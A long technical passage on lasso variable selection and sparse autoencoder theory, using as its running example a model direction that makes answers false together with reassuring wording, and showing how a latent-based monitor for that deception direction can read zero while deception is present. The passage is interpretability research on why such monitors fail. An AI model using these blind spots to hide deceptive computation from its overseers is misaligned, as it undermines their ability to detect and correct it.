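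For instance, if every predictor is √0.9 f + √0.1 uⱼ, where f is a shared factor and the uⱼ are independent, each pair has a correlation of 0.9. After f is split off, the remainders are uncorrelated, so they satisfy the irrepresentable condition. To show why this helps, Fan and colleagues simulated 200 equally correlated predictors, 10 of them true. As the correlation rose towards 0.95, the lasso selected false variables earlier and found the exact set of true predictors less often.

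Fan and colleagues designed the method for correlated predictors, but it can also help when a cause is missing. If f affects y, its unpenalised coefficient can absorb the effect that would otherwise be attributed to the proxies. This works only if there are few factors and each influences a large share of the predictors. In the example above, x₁ influences only one of the remaining candidates, so principal component analysis cannot separate it out. The method also treats the factors as a nuisance to remove, so an analyst who looks only at the selected remainders may overlook a factor that is the cause.

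### False variables without correlated causes

The lasso can select false variables early even when the predictors are independent, so that none is a proxy for another. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) simulates 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent predictors. The 200 true variables each had a coefficient of 4, and the noise had a variance of 1. These signals are strong enough that the 200 largest least-squares coefficients almost always belong to the true variables. But in one run, the lasso had selected 9 false variables by the time it had found half of the true ones. When it had found all 200 true variables, 19% of its selection was false. Over 100 runs, the first false variable entered after 32 true ones on average.

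The lasso selects false variables because it shrinks coefficients. When it has found half of the true variables, λ is close to 4, and each of the 200 true variables still has roughly λ of its coefficient left in the residual. An irrelevant variable has an accidental correlation with each of them, typically about 1/√1010. Together these give it a covariance with the residual of about λ√(200/1010), or 0.44λ, and it enters if that covariance happens to exceed λ. This estimate is crude, and suggests about 20 false variables where the simulation had 9. But it explains why stronger signals don't help, since they leave correspondingly larger remainders.

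Su and colleagues proved that if the true variables make up a fixed share of the candidates, no λ can make both the share of false selections and the share of missed variables arbitrarily small, even without noise. The problem fades when very few variables are true, though not always quickly. With 250 observations and 18 true variables among 1,000 candidates, an average of 13.4% of the selected variables were false when the last true variable entered.

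Tuning the penalty for prediction adds to the problem because it leads to selecting more noise variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann showed this in *Stability Selection* (2008) with measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which broke any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome, vitamin production. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty still selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

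The adaptive lasso directly reduces the shrinkage by penalizing coefficients less if they are large in a first estimate, so less of their effect remains in the residual. In Su and colleagues' simulation, least squares would give an excellent first estimate, but only because there are slightly more observations than candidates. With fewer observations than candidates, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, and the analyst needs a good enough first estimate from another method.

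### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed a different remedy, which repeats the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables chosen in a large share of the runs, say 90%. A noise variable that enters one run by chance is unlikely to enter most of the others. In the gene experiment, the first four variables this method chose were all unshuffled genes.

The method comes with a bound on errors. If the runs select q of d candidates on average and the threshold is t, the expected number of false selections is at most

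q² / ((2t − 1)d)

With 4,088 candidates, a threshold of 0.9 and an average of 57 selected variables, the expected number of false selections is at most 1. This bound assumes that the base method does better than random guessing and that the irrelevant variables are interchangeable, so none is more likely to be selected than another. A proxy violates the second assumption because its correlation with the cause makes it much more likely to be selected than ordinary noise.

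Resampling therefore can't expose a proxy that the lasso selects every time. In the three-variable example with λ = 3, the lasso selects x₃ alone on the full data. With enough observations, it makes the same choice on nearly every random half, so the selection frequency is near 100% for x₃ and near zero for x₁ and x₂. The selection is stable because the correlations that produce the mistake are present in every subsample. The gene experiment could not have revealed this weakness, because shuffling turned the other genes into noise, so none of them could serve as proxies for the six unshuffled genes.

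Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If the lasso selects one of two copies at random, each is selected in about half the runs and may miss the threshold, even though every run includes the signal they share. Faletto and Bien simulated ten proxies that each had a correlation of 0.9 with a strong hidden cause, and many of the weaker true variables ranked above them. To fix this, they count how often the lasso selects any member of a cluster. The analyst must know or estimate the clusters, and a cluster that contains both m and p will pass the threshold without showing which of them matters.

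The published version of *Stability Selection* (2010) includes a variant, the randomised lasso, that can remove some persistent proxies by changing the penalties at random in each run. Suppose each variable has an even chance of a normal penalty or one 2.5 times as large. One unit of x₃ replaces ⅔ of a unit of each cause. If x₃ has the large penalty and at least one cause has the normal one, this replacement adds more penalty than it removes, so the lasso leaves x₃ out when λ is small. This happens in ⅜ of the runs, so the lasso selects x₃ in about 62% of them, but selects x₁ and x₂ in close to 100%. A threshold of 90% then keeps both causes and excludes the proxy.

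This variant works because the proxy helps only by reducing the penalty. If the cause is noisy or missing, the proxy also reduces the prediction error, so when λ is small enough, it enters the model regardless of its penalty weight.

### Selecting variables and finding causes

Even when the analyst has measured everything exactly, a correct selection method can select variables that are not causes. Suppose m makes an answer false, and the model then adds more reassuring wording, w, the more false the answer is. Let the degree of falsehood be y = m + e, and let w = y + u, where m, e and u are independent with variance 1. A regression of y on m and w gives each a coefficient of 0.5. The wording is a consequence of the falsehood, but it helps to predict y because it contains information about e, so even a perfect selection method would select it.

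Data from a single environment can't always show the direction of cause and effect, but data from several environments can help. *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) introduces invariant causal prediction, a method based on the idea that a regression of y on all its direct causes stays the same when conditions change elsewhere in the system. The method tests whether the regression on each subset of candidates has the same coefficients and residual variance in every environment. It then selects only the variables that appear in all the subsets that pass.

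In the example, suppose a second environment raises the variance of m from 1 to 4 and changes nothing else.

| Predictors of y | First environment | Second environment | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | residual variance 2 | residual variance 5 | no |
| m | coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | coefficient 1, residual variance 1 | yes |
| w | coefficient 0.67, residual variance 0.67 | coefficient 0.83, residual variance 0.83 | no |
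| m and w | coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | yes |

Two subsets pass, and m is the only variable in both, so the method selects m and leaves out w. If the tests have a 5% error rate, the probability that every selected variable is a direct cause is at least 95%. This guarantee assumes that the environments don't change how y responds to its causes, and that no hidden variable affects both y and the candidates. When a cause is missing, often no subset passes and the method selects nothing.

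The environments also have to change the distribution of y. If a researcher changes only the tone of the prompts, so that u varies more and m does not, y has the same distribution in both environments. The empty subset then passes too, and since it shares no variable with the others, the method again selects nothing. Testing every subset also becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows, since 20 candidates already have more than a million subsets. A researcher with thousands of latents must shorten the list first, and if they use the lasso, it may discard the cause before any invariance test.

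## If the right directions are in the dictionary, will the sparse code use them?

Suppose training has produced a latent for m, the direction that makes the model's answers false, and another for p, the direction for reassuring wording. The SAE must still represent each activation with a few latents, and it may use the wrong ones. If D is fixed and the code minimises the penalised loss, finding the code is a lasso problem, and most lasso theory applies once its terms are translated.

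### One activation as a regression

The response is now a single activation x, and its coordinates take the place of the observations.

| Lasso regression | Sparse code for one activation |
|---|---|
| Response y | Activation x |
| Observations | Coordinates of x |
| Predictors | Dictionary directions (columns of D) |
| Coefficients | Latent values z |
| Correlation between two predictors | Cosine similarity between two directions |
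| Noise | The part of x that the right directions don't explain |

The number of observations is fixed because each coordinate of the activation is one observation. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 2,304 coordinates, so a dictionary of 16,384 directions has about seven predictors for every observation. More text gives more activations, but each one is a new regression and adds no observations to the others. Most SAEs also allow only nonnegative latent values, which changes the recovery condition slightly.

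### Cosine and co-occurrence

People call two directions "correlated" when the angle between them is small (high cosine) or when they are often active on the same tokens (co-occurrence). When D is fixed, the lasso's recovery condition involves only the cosine.

In the running example, m and p often occur together. But if their directions are perpendicular, the lasso can still separate them. It sets the latent for m to the strength of m minus λ, regardless of the strength of p. Conversely, the directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday" could have a cosine of 0.8 and almost never be active on the same token.

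The best code for a token depends only on that token's activation and on D, so the code will not use p in place of m merely because the two usually occur together. Co-occurrence is the relevant correlation in a different regression, where a researcher predicts falsehood from latent values across many answers, because each answer is then one observation.

Co-occurrence also matters when the SAE learns D. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves that in an optimal learned dictionary, the cosines between one direction and the others have to fit the values that the other latents take while that one is off. Learning therefore ties the angles to co-occurrence, but once D is fixed, only the angles affect the best code.

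### The recovery condition

Let S be the set of directions that are really present in x, all with positive strengths, and let D_S contain those columns of D. The lasso's two rules become:

- If latent j is active, the projection of the residual onto dⱼ equals λ.
- If latent j is inactive, that projection is at most λ.

The rule for inactive latents has no lower limit, because a direction that points away from the residual could only help with a negative value. If the code uses exactly the latents in S, shrinkage leaves a residual of λ D_S (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ 1, where 1 is a list of ones. The inactive latents stay off if

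dⱼᵀ D_S (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ 1 < 1 for every inactive j

This is the irrepresentable condition again, with the cosines in D_SᵀD_S and dⱼᵀD_S replacing the correlations in Σ_SS and Σ_jS, and every sign equal to +1. Signal processing researchers call it the Fuchs condition. Dossal, Chabanol and colleagues use both names in *Sharp Support Recovery from Noisy Random Measurements by L1 minimization* (2011). Their version has an absolute value on the left, which is unnecessary for nonnegative codes.

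Plumbley explains in *Polar Polytopes and Recovery of Sparse Representations* that Tropp's exact recovery condition is the stricter version, which must hold for every combination of signs. Nonnegative codes don't need it because all their signs are known to be positive.

In an ordinary regression, one set of true variables applies to the whole dataset. Here each token has its own S, so the same dictionary can give the right code for some tokens and the wrong code for others.

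Real activations are never exact sums of a few dictionary directions. Itoh, Duarte and Parente (2015), in *Perfect Recovery Conditions For Non-Negative Sparse Modeling*, analyse the nonnegative lasso with an arbitrary distortion added to the signal. Let e be the part of x that no combination of the directions in S can explain. Then an inactive latent stays off only if

dⱼᵀe ≤ λ (1 − the condition's value for j)

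With λ = 0.5 and a value of 0.9, the limit is 0.05, so even a slight projection of e onto dⱼ turns the latent on. The unexplained part was up to 35% of the variance in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. A larger λ raises the limit, but it also turns off weak latents that should be active.

### Two directions and their sum

The condition can fail even when the dictionary contains exactly the right directions. Let m and p be perpendicular and both active with strength 1, so x = m + p. Suppose the dictionary also contains the combined direction q = (m + p)/√2, which has unit length and a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. The condition's value for q is

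qᵀ(m + p) = 2/√2 = 1.41

This is above 1, so the lasso will not return m and p alone at any λ. The penalty is smaller for q because rebuilding x from m and p takes two latents with values of 1, which total 2, while q alone rebuilds it perfectly with a value of 1.41. At λ = 0.1, after shrinkage, the loss is 0.19 with m and p and 0.14 with q. q replaces both directions completely, unlike the proxy in the three-variable example, which contained some irrelevant noise that limited how much of the causes it could replace.

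If the strengths differ, the weaker direction disappears from the code. For example, a lie with heavy reassurance, x = m + 3p, can also be written as 1.41q + 2p. The coefficients then sum to 3.41 instead of 4, so the lasso uses the latents for q and p and leaves the latent for m at zero. A monitor on the latent for m would read zero, even though m is in the dictionary and present in the activation. On a lie without reassurance, the condition's value for q is only 0.71, so the latent for m works as intended. Feature absorption similarly leaves a latent at zero when its feature is present.

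Plumbley describes the same problem geometrically. When three directions lie in a plane and one is between the other two, the code with the lowest sparsity penalty for a positive mixture of the outer two always uses the middle one.

The network might have a direction for reassuring lies, and later layers might use it, so q isn't necessarily wrong. But m + p and 1.41q are the same vector, so we can't tell from x which description matches the network's computation. The sparse code uses whichever has the lower penalty.

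### How many directions can be active at once?

Checking the condition requires knowing S, which the code is supposed to find. Researchers have therefore looked for properties of D that guarantee recovery for every set of up to k active directions.

The easiest to compute is the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different directions. If k directions are active, the condition's value is at most kμ/(1 − (k − 1)μ). This is below 1 whenever

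k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The formula is Zhao and Yu's limit of 1/(2k − 1) on the correlations, solved for k. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, μ is near 0.13, so the right-hand side is about 4.3 and the guarantee covers at most 4 active directions. SAEs normally use far more. For example, an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) averaged about 36 active latents per token.

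A better arrangement of directions would not help enough. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) discusses the Welch bounds, which limit how far apart a given number of directions can be. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the coherence must be at least 0.019, so the guarantee could never cover more than 26 active directions.

The coherence of the whole dictionary is also a poor guide to how much the latents active together overlap. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compared SAEs on small language models using the Babel function, which adds up a direction's cosines with a group of others. TopK and ReLU SAEs learned less coherent dictionaries than an SAE based on matching pursuit, which picks one direction at a time. Yet the directions they activated together often overlapped more.

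The spark of D is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is larger than 2k, no activation has two different exact codes with k or fewer active latents, because subtracting one code from the other would combine at most 2k columns into zero. In 2,304 dimensions the spark can be as high as 2,305, which would make codes with up to 1,152 active latents unique. But q = (m + p)/√2 makes three columns dependent, which lowers the spark of the whole dictionary to 3. The guarantee then covers only codes with one active latent, even though most activations don't involve m, p or q.

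*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that, in an idealised classifier with enough dimensions, sparse underlying variables can be recovered from the activations if the spark of the true mixing matrix is above 2k. However, uniqueness is a weak guarantee, because it assumes an exact fit and doesn't imply that the lasso will find the unique sparse code.

The restricted isometry property is stronger. D has this property at order s if, for every code z with at most s active latents,

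(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. In other words, no small group of directions comes close to cancelling out. The conjunction example violates this as badly as possible, because the code that gives m and p the value 1 and q the value −1.41 has a squared length of 4 but produces the zero vector. Two near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.95 also violate it, since their difference has a squared length of 0.1 instead of 2. *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso* (2009) shows that the property, with small enough constants, implies a weak form of the irrepresentable condition.

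Nobody can check the restricted isometry property directly on a large dictionary, because 4,096 directions form about 10⁹⁶ sets of 40. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, measure it only on combinations that occur in the data. They also prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still give different codes. In one experiment on the small model Pythia-160M, they penalised violations of the property during training, then computed codes with a separate sparse solver. The overlap between the active latents of two training runs rose from 0.40 to 0.47 (1 would be a perfect match), although the dictionaries matched slightly less well than before. Separating the directions better therefore seems to make codes more reproducible even when it doesn't do the same for the dictionary.

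### Why average cases are kinder

The coherence bound assumes that every active direction has the largest possible cosine, μ, with the same inactive direction, and that none of these cosines cancel. In a random dictionary, most cosines are far smaller than μ, and positive and negative ones largely cancel. With 40 active directions in 2,304 dimensions, the condition's value is about ±0.13 for a typical inactive direction, and the largest value among 16,384 directions is only about 0.6.

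Dossal and colleagues worked out the limit for random dictionaries. For most sets of active directions, the lasso finds the right set if the strengths are large enough compared with the noise and

k < d / (2 log N)

where d is the number of dimensions and N is the number of directions. Above this limit it usually fails, even without noise. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions the limit is about 119, compared with 4 from coherence.

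Smaller models leave less room below the limit. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, and O'Neill and colleagues' SAE had 16,896 directions, which gives a limit of about 39 active latents per token. The SAE averaged 36, so tokens with more active latents than average may well exceed the limit. The pairs of SAEs that Nelson and colleagues compared had 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, for a limit of about 46, and used 40 latents per token.

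Learned dictionaries aren't random, and their directions for related concepts may be much closer together than random directions would be. A dictionary with a single combined direction like q can look almost random by most measures, yet it gives the wrong code whenever m and p are both active. The average-case result therefore gives the most reassurance about unrelated directions, and a proxy that resembles the mechanism needs a separate check.

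### What changes with TopK?

The irrepresentable condition arises from the residual that shrinkage leaves, so it doesn't apply to TopK, which has no penalty and no shrinkage. Spark and restricted isometry still matter for TopK because they depend only on the dictionary and the number of active latents.

Removing the penalty does not ensure that the right code is chosen. In the earlier example x = m + 3p, with k = 2, the latents for m and p reconstruct x exactly, and so do the latents for q and p. The lasso favors q and p because their penalty is lower, while TopK's loss is zero for both pairs, so it favors neither. If m and p have equal strengths and k = 1, only q reconstructs the activation exactly. An ideal penalty on the number of active latents would also favor q here, since it needs one latent instead of two.

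Using the same k for every token also causes errors. The lasso can use 5 latents on a simple token and 60 on a complicated one. A TopK SAE with k = 40 can use up to 40 on each, so on the simple token it may use the extra latents to fit small remaining reconstruction errors. On the complicated token it has to leave out at least 20 features or represent several with one latent.

Even for a fixed k, finding the best set of latents would require searching over a huge number of combinations, which a TopK SAE doesn't do.

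### The amortisation gap

The conditions above describe the best code under the loss, but an SAE doesn't compute that code. A lasso solver repeatedly measures how the residual projects onto each direction and adjusts the latent values, so each value accounts for what the other latents already explain. An SAE's encoder makes only one pass, using a fast function that is learned once in training and applied to all activations. This is called amortised inference, and the difference between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes is called the amortisation gap.

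O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer encoder can't close this gap completely if there are more directions than dimensions and two or more can be active together. To see why in the smallest case, take three unit directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ in a plane, 120° apart, so they sum to zero. Suppose at most two are active at a time, and let w be the encoder's weights for the first latent.

1. When d₁ is active alone with strength 1, the latent should read 1, so w·d₁ = 1.
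2. When d₁ and d₂ are both active with strength 1, it should still read 1, so w·d₂ = 0.
3. By the same argument for d₁ and d₃, w·d₃ = 0.
4. Adding these gives w·(d₁ + d₂ + d₃) = 1, but the sum in brackets is zero, so the result should be 0.

No choice of w satisfies all of these conditions. Adding an offset doesn't help, because the latent's value has to be correct at every strength. A lasso solver doesn't have this problem, and its code approaches the true one as λ falls.

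This is a worst-case result about exact values. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it doesn't contradict earlier proofs that a one-layer encoder close to the true dictionary can find the right active set for most random codes. In the example, when d₁ and d₂ are active with strength 1, an encoder that projects x onto each direction outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The correct latents are active, although their values are too small.

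One-pass encoding can also select the wrong latents. Suppose two perpendicular directions are active with strengths 3 and 1, and an inactive direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the stronger one and 0 with the weaker one. Projecting onto the three directions gives 3, 1 and 1.5, so TopK with k = 2 keeps the inactive direction and drops the weaker active one. The condition's value is 0.5, so the lasso selects only the two active directions for any λ below 1. If the weaker direction is m, the TopK code omits the mechanism even though the lasso can recover it with the same dictionary.

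Training can adjust the encoder's weights to avoid such errors on common combinations of features. But the weights then depend on which features occur together in the training text, so co-occurrence can affect the codes even when D is fixed. For instance, if lies in the training text nearly always come with reassurance, the encoder may respond partly to p when it computes the latent for m, and so compute the wrong value for a lie without reassurance.

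Experiments have found gaps of different sizes. O'Neill and colleagues tested encoders on 16 known directions in 8 dimensions. A more complex encoder produced codes that matched the true ones nearly 10% better than the one-layer encoder's, and optimising the code for each activation did best. They did not test TopK encoders. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a TopK-style encoder and a form of matching pursuit shared about 82% of their chosen latents, and that matching pursuit reduced the error only slightly. This comparison probably understates the gap, because the matching pursuit used also chose its latents in one pass.

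Better encoders don't reliably give better features on real models either. Nelson and colleagues replaced the one-layer encoder with a five-step one. On synthetic data, two training runs with the new encoder agreed almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, the new encoder lowered the reconstruction error, but the runs agreed less than they had with the one-layer encoder. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), SAEs based on matching pursuit reconstruct Gemma 2 2B's activations better than one-pass SAEs but do worse when a classifier must identify concepts from only a few latents.

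Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault, in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They generated activations from known directions and held back certain combinations of features during training. With the true dictionary, a lasso solver produced codes that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the true ones, for dictionaries of 50 to 10,000 directions. A classifier trained on these codes was about 97% accurate on the held-out combinations. With dictionaries that SAEs had learned, the same solver did hardly better than the SAEs' own encoders, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong.

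## Under what conditions can the directions themselves be learned?

The recovery condition assumes that the dictionary already contains the right directions. An SAE has to learn the directions and the codes together from activations alone. Whether training can find the right directions depends on identifiability, meaning that the data and the objective allow only one answer, apart from order, sign and scale.

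### Why is learning D harder than using it?

With D fixed, the penalised loss is convex in the code, so a solver that keeps reducing the loss reaches the best code. Learning D as well makes the problem non-convex. If (m, p) is the best dictionary, then (p, m), the same directions in the other order, is equally good. But halfway between the two, both columns point along m + p, and the dictionary can't represent m and p separately. The loss is therefore higher between these equally good solutions, and training can also settle in a poor local minimum.

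Reconstruction error can't identify the right directions either. Let m and p be perpendicular, and let q = (m + p)/√2 and r = (m − p)/√2. Any weighted sum of m and p is also a weighted sum of q and r, so both dictionaries can reconstruct every activation exactly, and only sparsity can distinguish them. If latents may be negative, an activation containing only m or only p at strength 1 has latents whose absolute values add up to 1 with the true dictionary (m and p) and 1.41 with the rotated one (q and r). For an activation containing both, each at strength 1, the sums are 2 and 1.41.

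Suppose that, of 1,000 activations, 400 contain only m, 400 contain only p and 200 contain both. The sparsity penalty totals 1,200 for the true dictionary and 1,414 for the rotated one, so minimising it favours the true dictionary. If instead 100 contain only m, 100 contain only p and 800 contain both, the totals are 1,800 and 1,414, and minimising the penalty favours the rotated dictionary.

### What do the classical guarantees assume?

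Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, worked out when the true dictionary is a local minimum, meaning that no small change to it lowers the sum of absolute latent values while keeping the reconstruction exact. They proved this for dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions. For two perpendicular directions with positive strengths, their condition reduces to

total strength of p on tokens without m > total strength of p on tokens with m

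together with the same inequality with m and p exchanged. To see where it comes from, tilt the direction for p slightly towards m. On tokens with both, the latent for p now supplies a little of m, so the latent for m can be smaller. On tokens with p alone, the latent for m has to go negative to cancel the unwanted part. The tilt lowers the penalty if the savings are larger than the costs.

In the running example, suppose m is present in 1,000 deceptive answers and p in 950 of them, all at equal strength. Adding enough honest text with reassuring wording would satisfy the inequality for p. The inequality for m would still fail, because m occurs without p in only 50 answers. To satisfy it, the data would need more deceptive answers without reassuring wording than with it.

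Gribonval and Schnass also analysed random codes, in which each latent is independently nonzero with probability θ and has a Gaussian value. With enough activations, the true dictionary is very likely to be a local minimum if

μ₂ < 1 − θ

Here μ₂ measures how much one direction overlaps with all the others. It is the largest value, over all directions, of the square root of the sum of a direction's squared cosines with the others. The number of activations only has to grow like d log d, where d is the number of dimensions, so the amount of data is hardly an obstacle for SAEs.

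The other assumptions are harder to meet. The theorem assumes Gaussian values, which are as often negative as positive, so the contributions of p on tokens with m mostly cancel. The latents of most SAEs are never negative, so they can't cancel this way. The theorem also doesn't cover dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, μ₂ is at least 2.47 for any arrangement, so the inequality can't hold.

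A local minimum may still be worse than some distant dictionary. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, ruled this out for square dictionaries, assuming that each latent is independently active with a small enough probability and that its values are random and symmetric around zero. With on the order of d log d activations and no noise, any exact factorisation at least as sparse as the true one is very likely to match it, up to order and scale.

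The proof considers linear readouts, which are weighted sums of an activation's coordinates. Each true latent is such a readout, and so is any combination of latents. Suppose two latents are each active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens. If they are independent, they are both active on about 10 tokens, and a combination of them is active on about 1,990. The individual latents are therefore the sparsest readouts.

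Strong co-occurrence reverses this. If the two latents are both active on 950 tokens, always with equal strength, their difference is active on only 100. That difference is then the sparsest readout, so a method that searches for sparse readouts will select it over either latent.

Spielman and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, which works if at most about √d latents are active at a time. In 2,304 dimensions, √d is 48, so a typical SAE's L0 might be low enough, depending on a constant the theorem doesn't specify. The requirements of independence and a square dictionary are less realistic than this limit on active latents.

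*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) allows more directions than dimensions and doesn't require independent latents. It assumes that each activation is an exact sum of at most k directions and that the spark of the true dictionary is above 2k. In one version of its theorem, the data include k + 1 randomly drawn activations for every possible set of k directions. Any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs all of them exactly, with at most k latents each, is then the true one up to order and scale, regardless of which algorithm found it.

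The number of activations this requires is

(k + 1) × (number of ways to choose k directions)

For 10 directions and k = 2, this is 3 × 45 = 135. For 4,096 directions and k = 40, it is about 10⁹⁸. This amount is enough but may be far more than needed.

Varied combinations help isolate m. Activations that contain m and p fill a plane, and activations that contain m and some other direction fill another plane. The two planes meet in the line along m. If m never occurs without p, every set of directions that includes m also includes p, so no intersection isolates m. All three guarantees depend on this variety, which comes from independent latents, a limit on co-occurrence, or a list of every combination.

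### Right directions with wrong codes

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a closed-form solution for a simplified SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and has no offsets or sparsity penalty. The paper assumes that the features are independent and that the directions that share dimensions form opposite pairs or regular polygons. Under these assumptions, one optimal dictionary consists of the true directions, but the codes can still be wrong.

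In one of their examples, features a, b and c have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. Features b and c point in opposite directions, and a is perpendicular to both. Because b and c largely cancel, the activation is 0.5 along a and 0.2 along b. The SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0), which shrinks b to a fifth of its strength and loses c. The reconstruction is perfect, but the squared error in the code is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Superposition itself destroys the information, since the activation contains only the difference between b and c.

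Cui and colleagues prove that these errors disappear as the features become extremely sparse, because almost no token then contains more than one. This is a much stronger requirement than ordinary sparsity. With 10,000 features that are each active on 0.1% of tokens, an average token still contains ten. Cui and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20-dimensional activations and found that SAE latents responded to fewer features on average as the features became sparser, which fits the theory.

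The true dictionary is not the only optimum, even for extremely sparse features. Suppose there are four features, along m, −m, p and −p. A ReLU SAE with latents along the rotated directions q, −q, r and −r reconstructs every activation exactly, although none of its directions is a feature. Cui and colleagues state that the solution is unique if the SAE has as many latents as there are features, but this case is a counterexample. It depends on the absence of a sparsity term, since a limit of one active latent per token would exclude the rotated dictionary. Their theorems on extreme sparsity also require that no two feature directions form an acute angle. At most 2d directions can meet this requirement in d dimensions, and many SAEs have far more latents than that.

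To improve recovery when features are less sparse, Cui and colleagues weight each coordinate's reconstruction error. They give smaller weights to coordinates that mix many features, so that interference there counts for less. Since this mixing can't be observed directly in a language model, they use variance as a stand-in. On Pythia-160M, written descriptions predicted a latent's activity more accurately with the new loss, by 3.8 percentage points on average and by 0.8 to 6.9 points depending on the layer. This score doesn't measure whether the latents match the model's own features.

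### What does the loss favour with unlimited data?

Some failures come from the objective and would remain even with a perfect optimiser and unlimited data. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that minimising the average loss can select directions that help reconstruction but are not features. It examines how much of the residual projects onto a direction above the sparsity threshold.

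A numerical example shows the effect. By the earlier result, a new latent lowers the loss by ½(s − λ)² on a token where its direction has strength s > λ. Suppose m and p are perpendicular, each has strength 1 when present, λ is 0.5, and the dictionary has no latents yet. Let q be the unit vector halfway between m and p. A latent along m lowers the loss by 0.125 on each token that contains m. A latent along q lowers it by 0.418 on tokens with both features and by 0.021 on tokens with only one. If 40% of tokens contain both features, 30% contain only m, and 30% contain only p, the average reduction per token is 0.088 for m and 0.180 for q.

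The combined direction q lowers the loss more than m does whenever the features occur together on more than about 12% of the tokens that contain either. Even at 10%, a direction tilted about 14° from m towards p does better than m. The first latent also changes what is left for later latents to reconstruct. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* traces some of the differences between training runs to this dependence on earlier selections.

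Because of the penalty, adding a direction can lower the loss even when the dictionary can already reconstruct everything without it. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves this for the average loss when a feature occupies several dimensions and the extra direction lies inside that feature's space. In the earlier example, adding the combination q has the same effect on tokens with both m and p, so training can favor a dictionary that contains q.

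Other theoretical work is more favourable. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, SAEs and related methods recover the features correctly at their global minima. The analysis of event regimes also finds recovery in some cases, such as when tokens with a single feature dominate. In practice, the disagreement is therefore about whether real features meet such conditions. In the running example, m and p clearly don't.

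### Recovering a direction and recovering when it is active

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that a latent having the right direction does not generally imply that it is active on the right tokens, or vice versa. In the example from Cui and colleagues, the latent for c had exactly the right direction but stayed at zero when c was present.

Suppose instead that a latent's encoder measures only m, but its dictionary direction is q. The latent is active on exactly the right tokens, but steering with it adds reassuring wording as well as deception. Monitoring depends on when a latent is active, and steering depends on its direction, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

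An SAE learns its encoder weights and dictionary directions separately, so a latent's encoder weights can point in a different direction from its dictionary direction. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, computed the inner product of the two for each latent. Many latents in standard SAEs had values near 1, but a substantial group had values near 0. Latents with higher values were more likely to have a close match in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and were somewhat easier to describe (a correlation of 0.32).

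### Can a stable dictionary still give unstable codes?

To prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and still give different codes, Nelson and colleagues constructed a dictionary with two ways to describe the same plane. In terms of the running example, it contains m, p, and two mixed directions proportional to m + ½p and ½m + p. The activation m + p can be coded as 1 and 1 on the latents for m and p, or as 0.75 and 0.75 on the mixed latents. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly with two latents, so a TopK loss is zero for either. A monitor on the latent for m would read 1 with one encoder and 0 with the other.

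The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, not that SAEs usually learn them. To rule them out, Nelson and colleagues require the restricted isometry property to hold for the set of latents active in either of two randomly drawn activations. If two SAEs meet this condition, reconstruct every activation almost perfectly, and have sufficiently varied codes, their dictionaries and codes nearly match. The remaining differences vanish as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

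"Varied enough" means, in part, that no two latents always occur together and that their strengths vary. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about how the strengths vary was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

Their modified TopK SAE uses the isometry penalty and five-step encoder described earlier, and also allows negative latent values, so one latent can represent a direction and its opposite. They made these changes one at a time, starting with the negative values. The table compares SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, using the codes from each SAE's own encoder.

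| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched directions | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| with negative values | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| and isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

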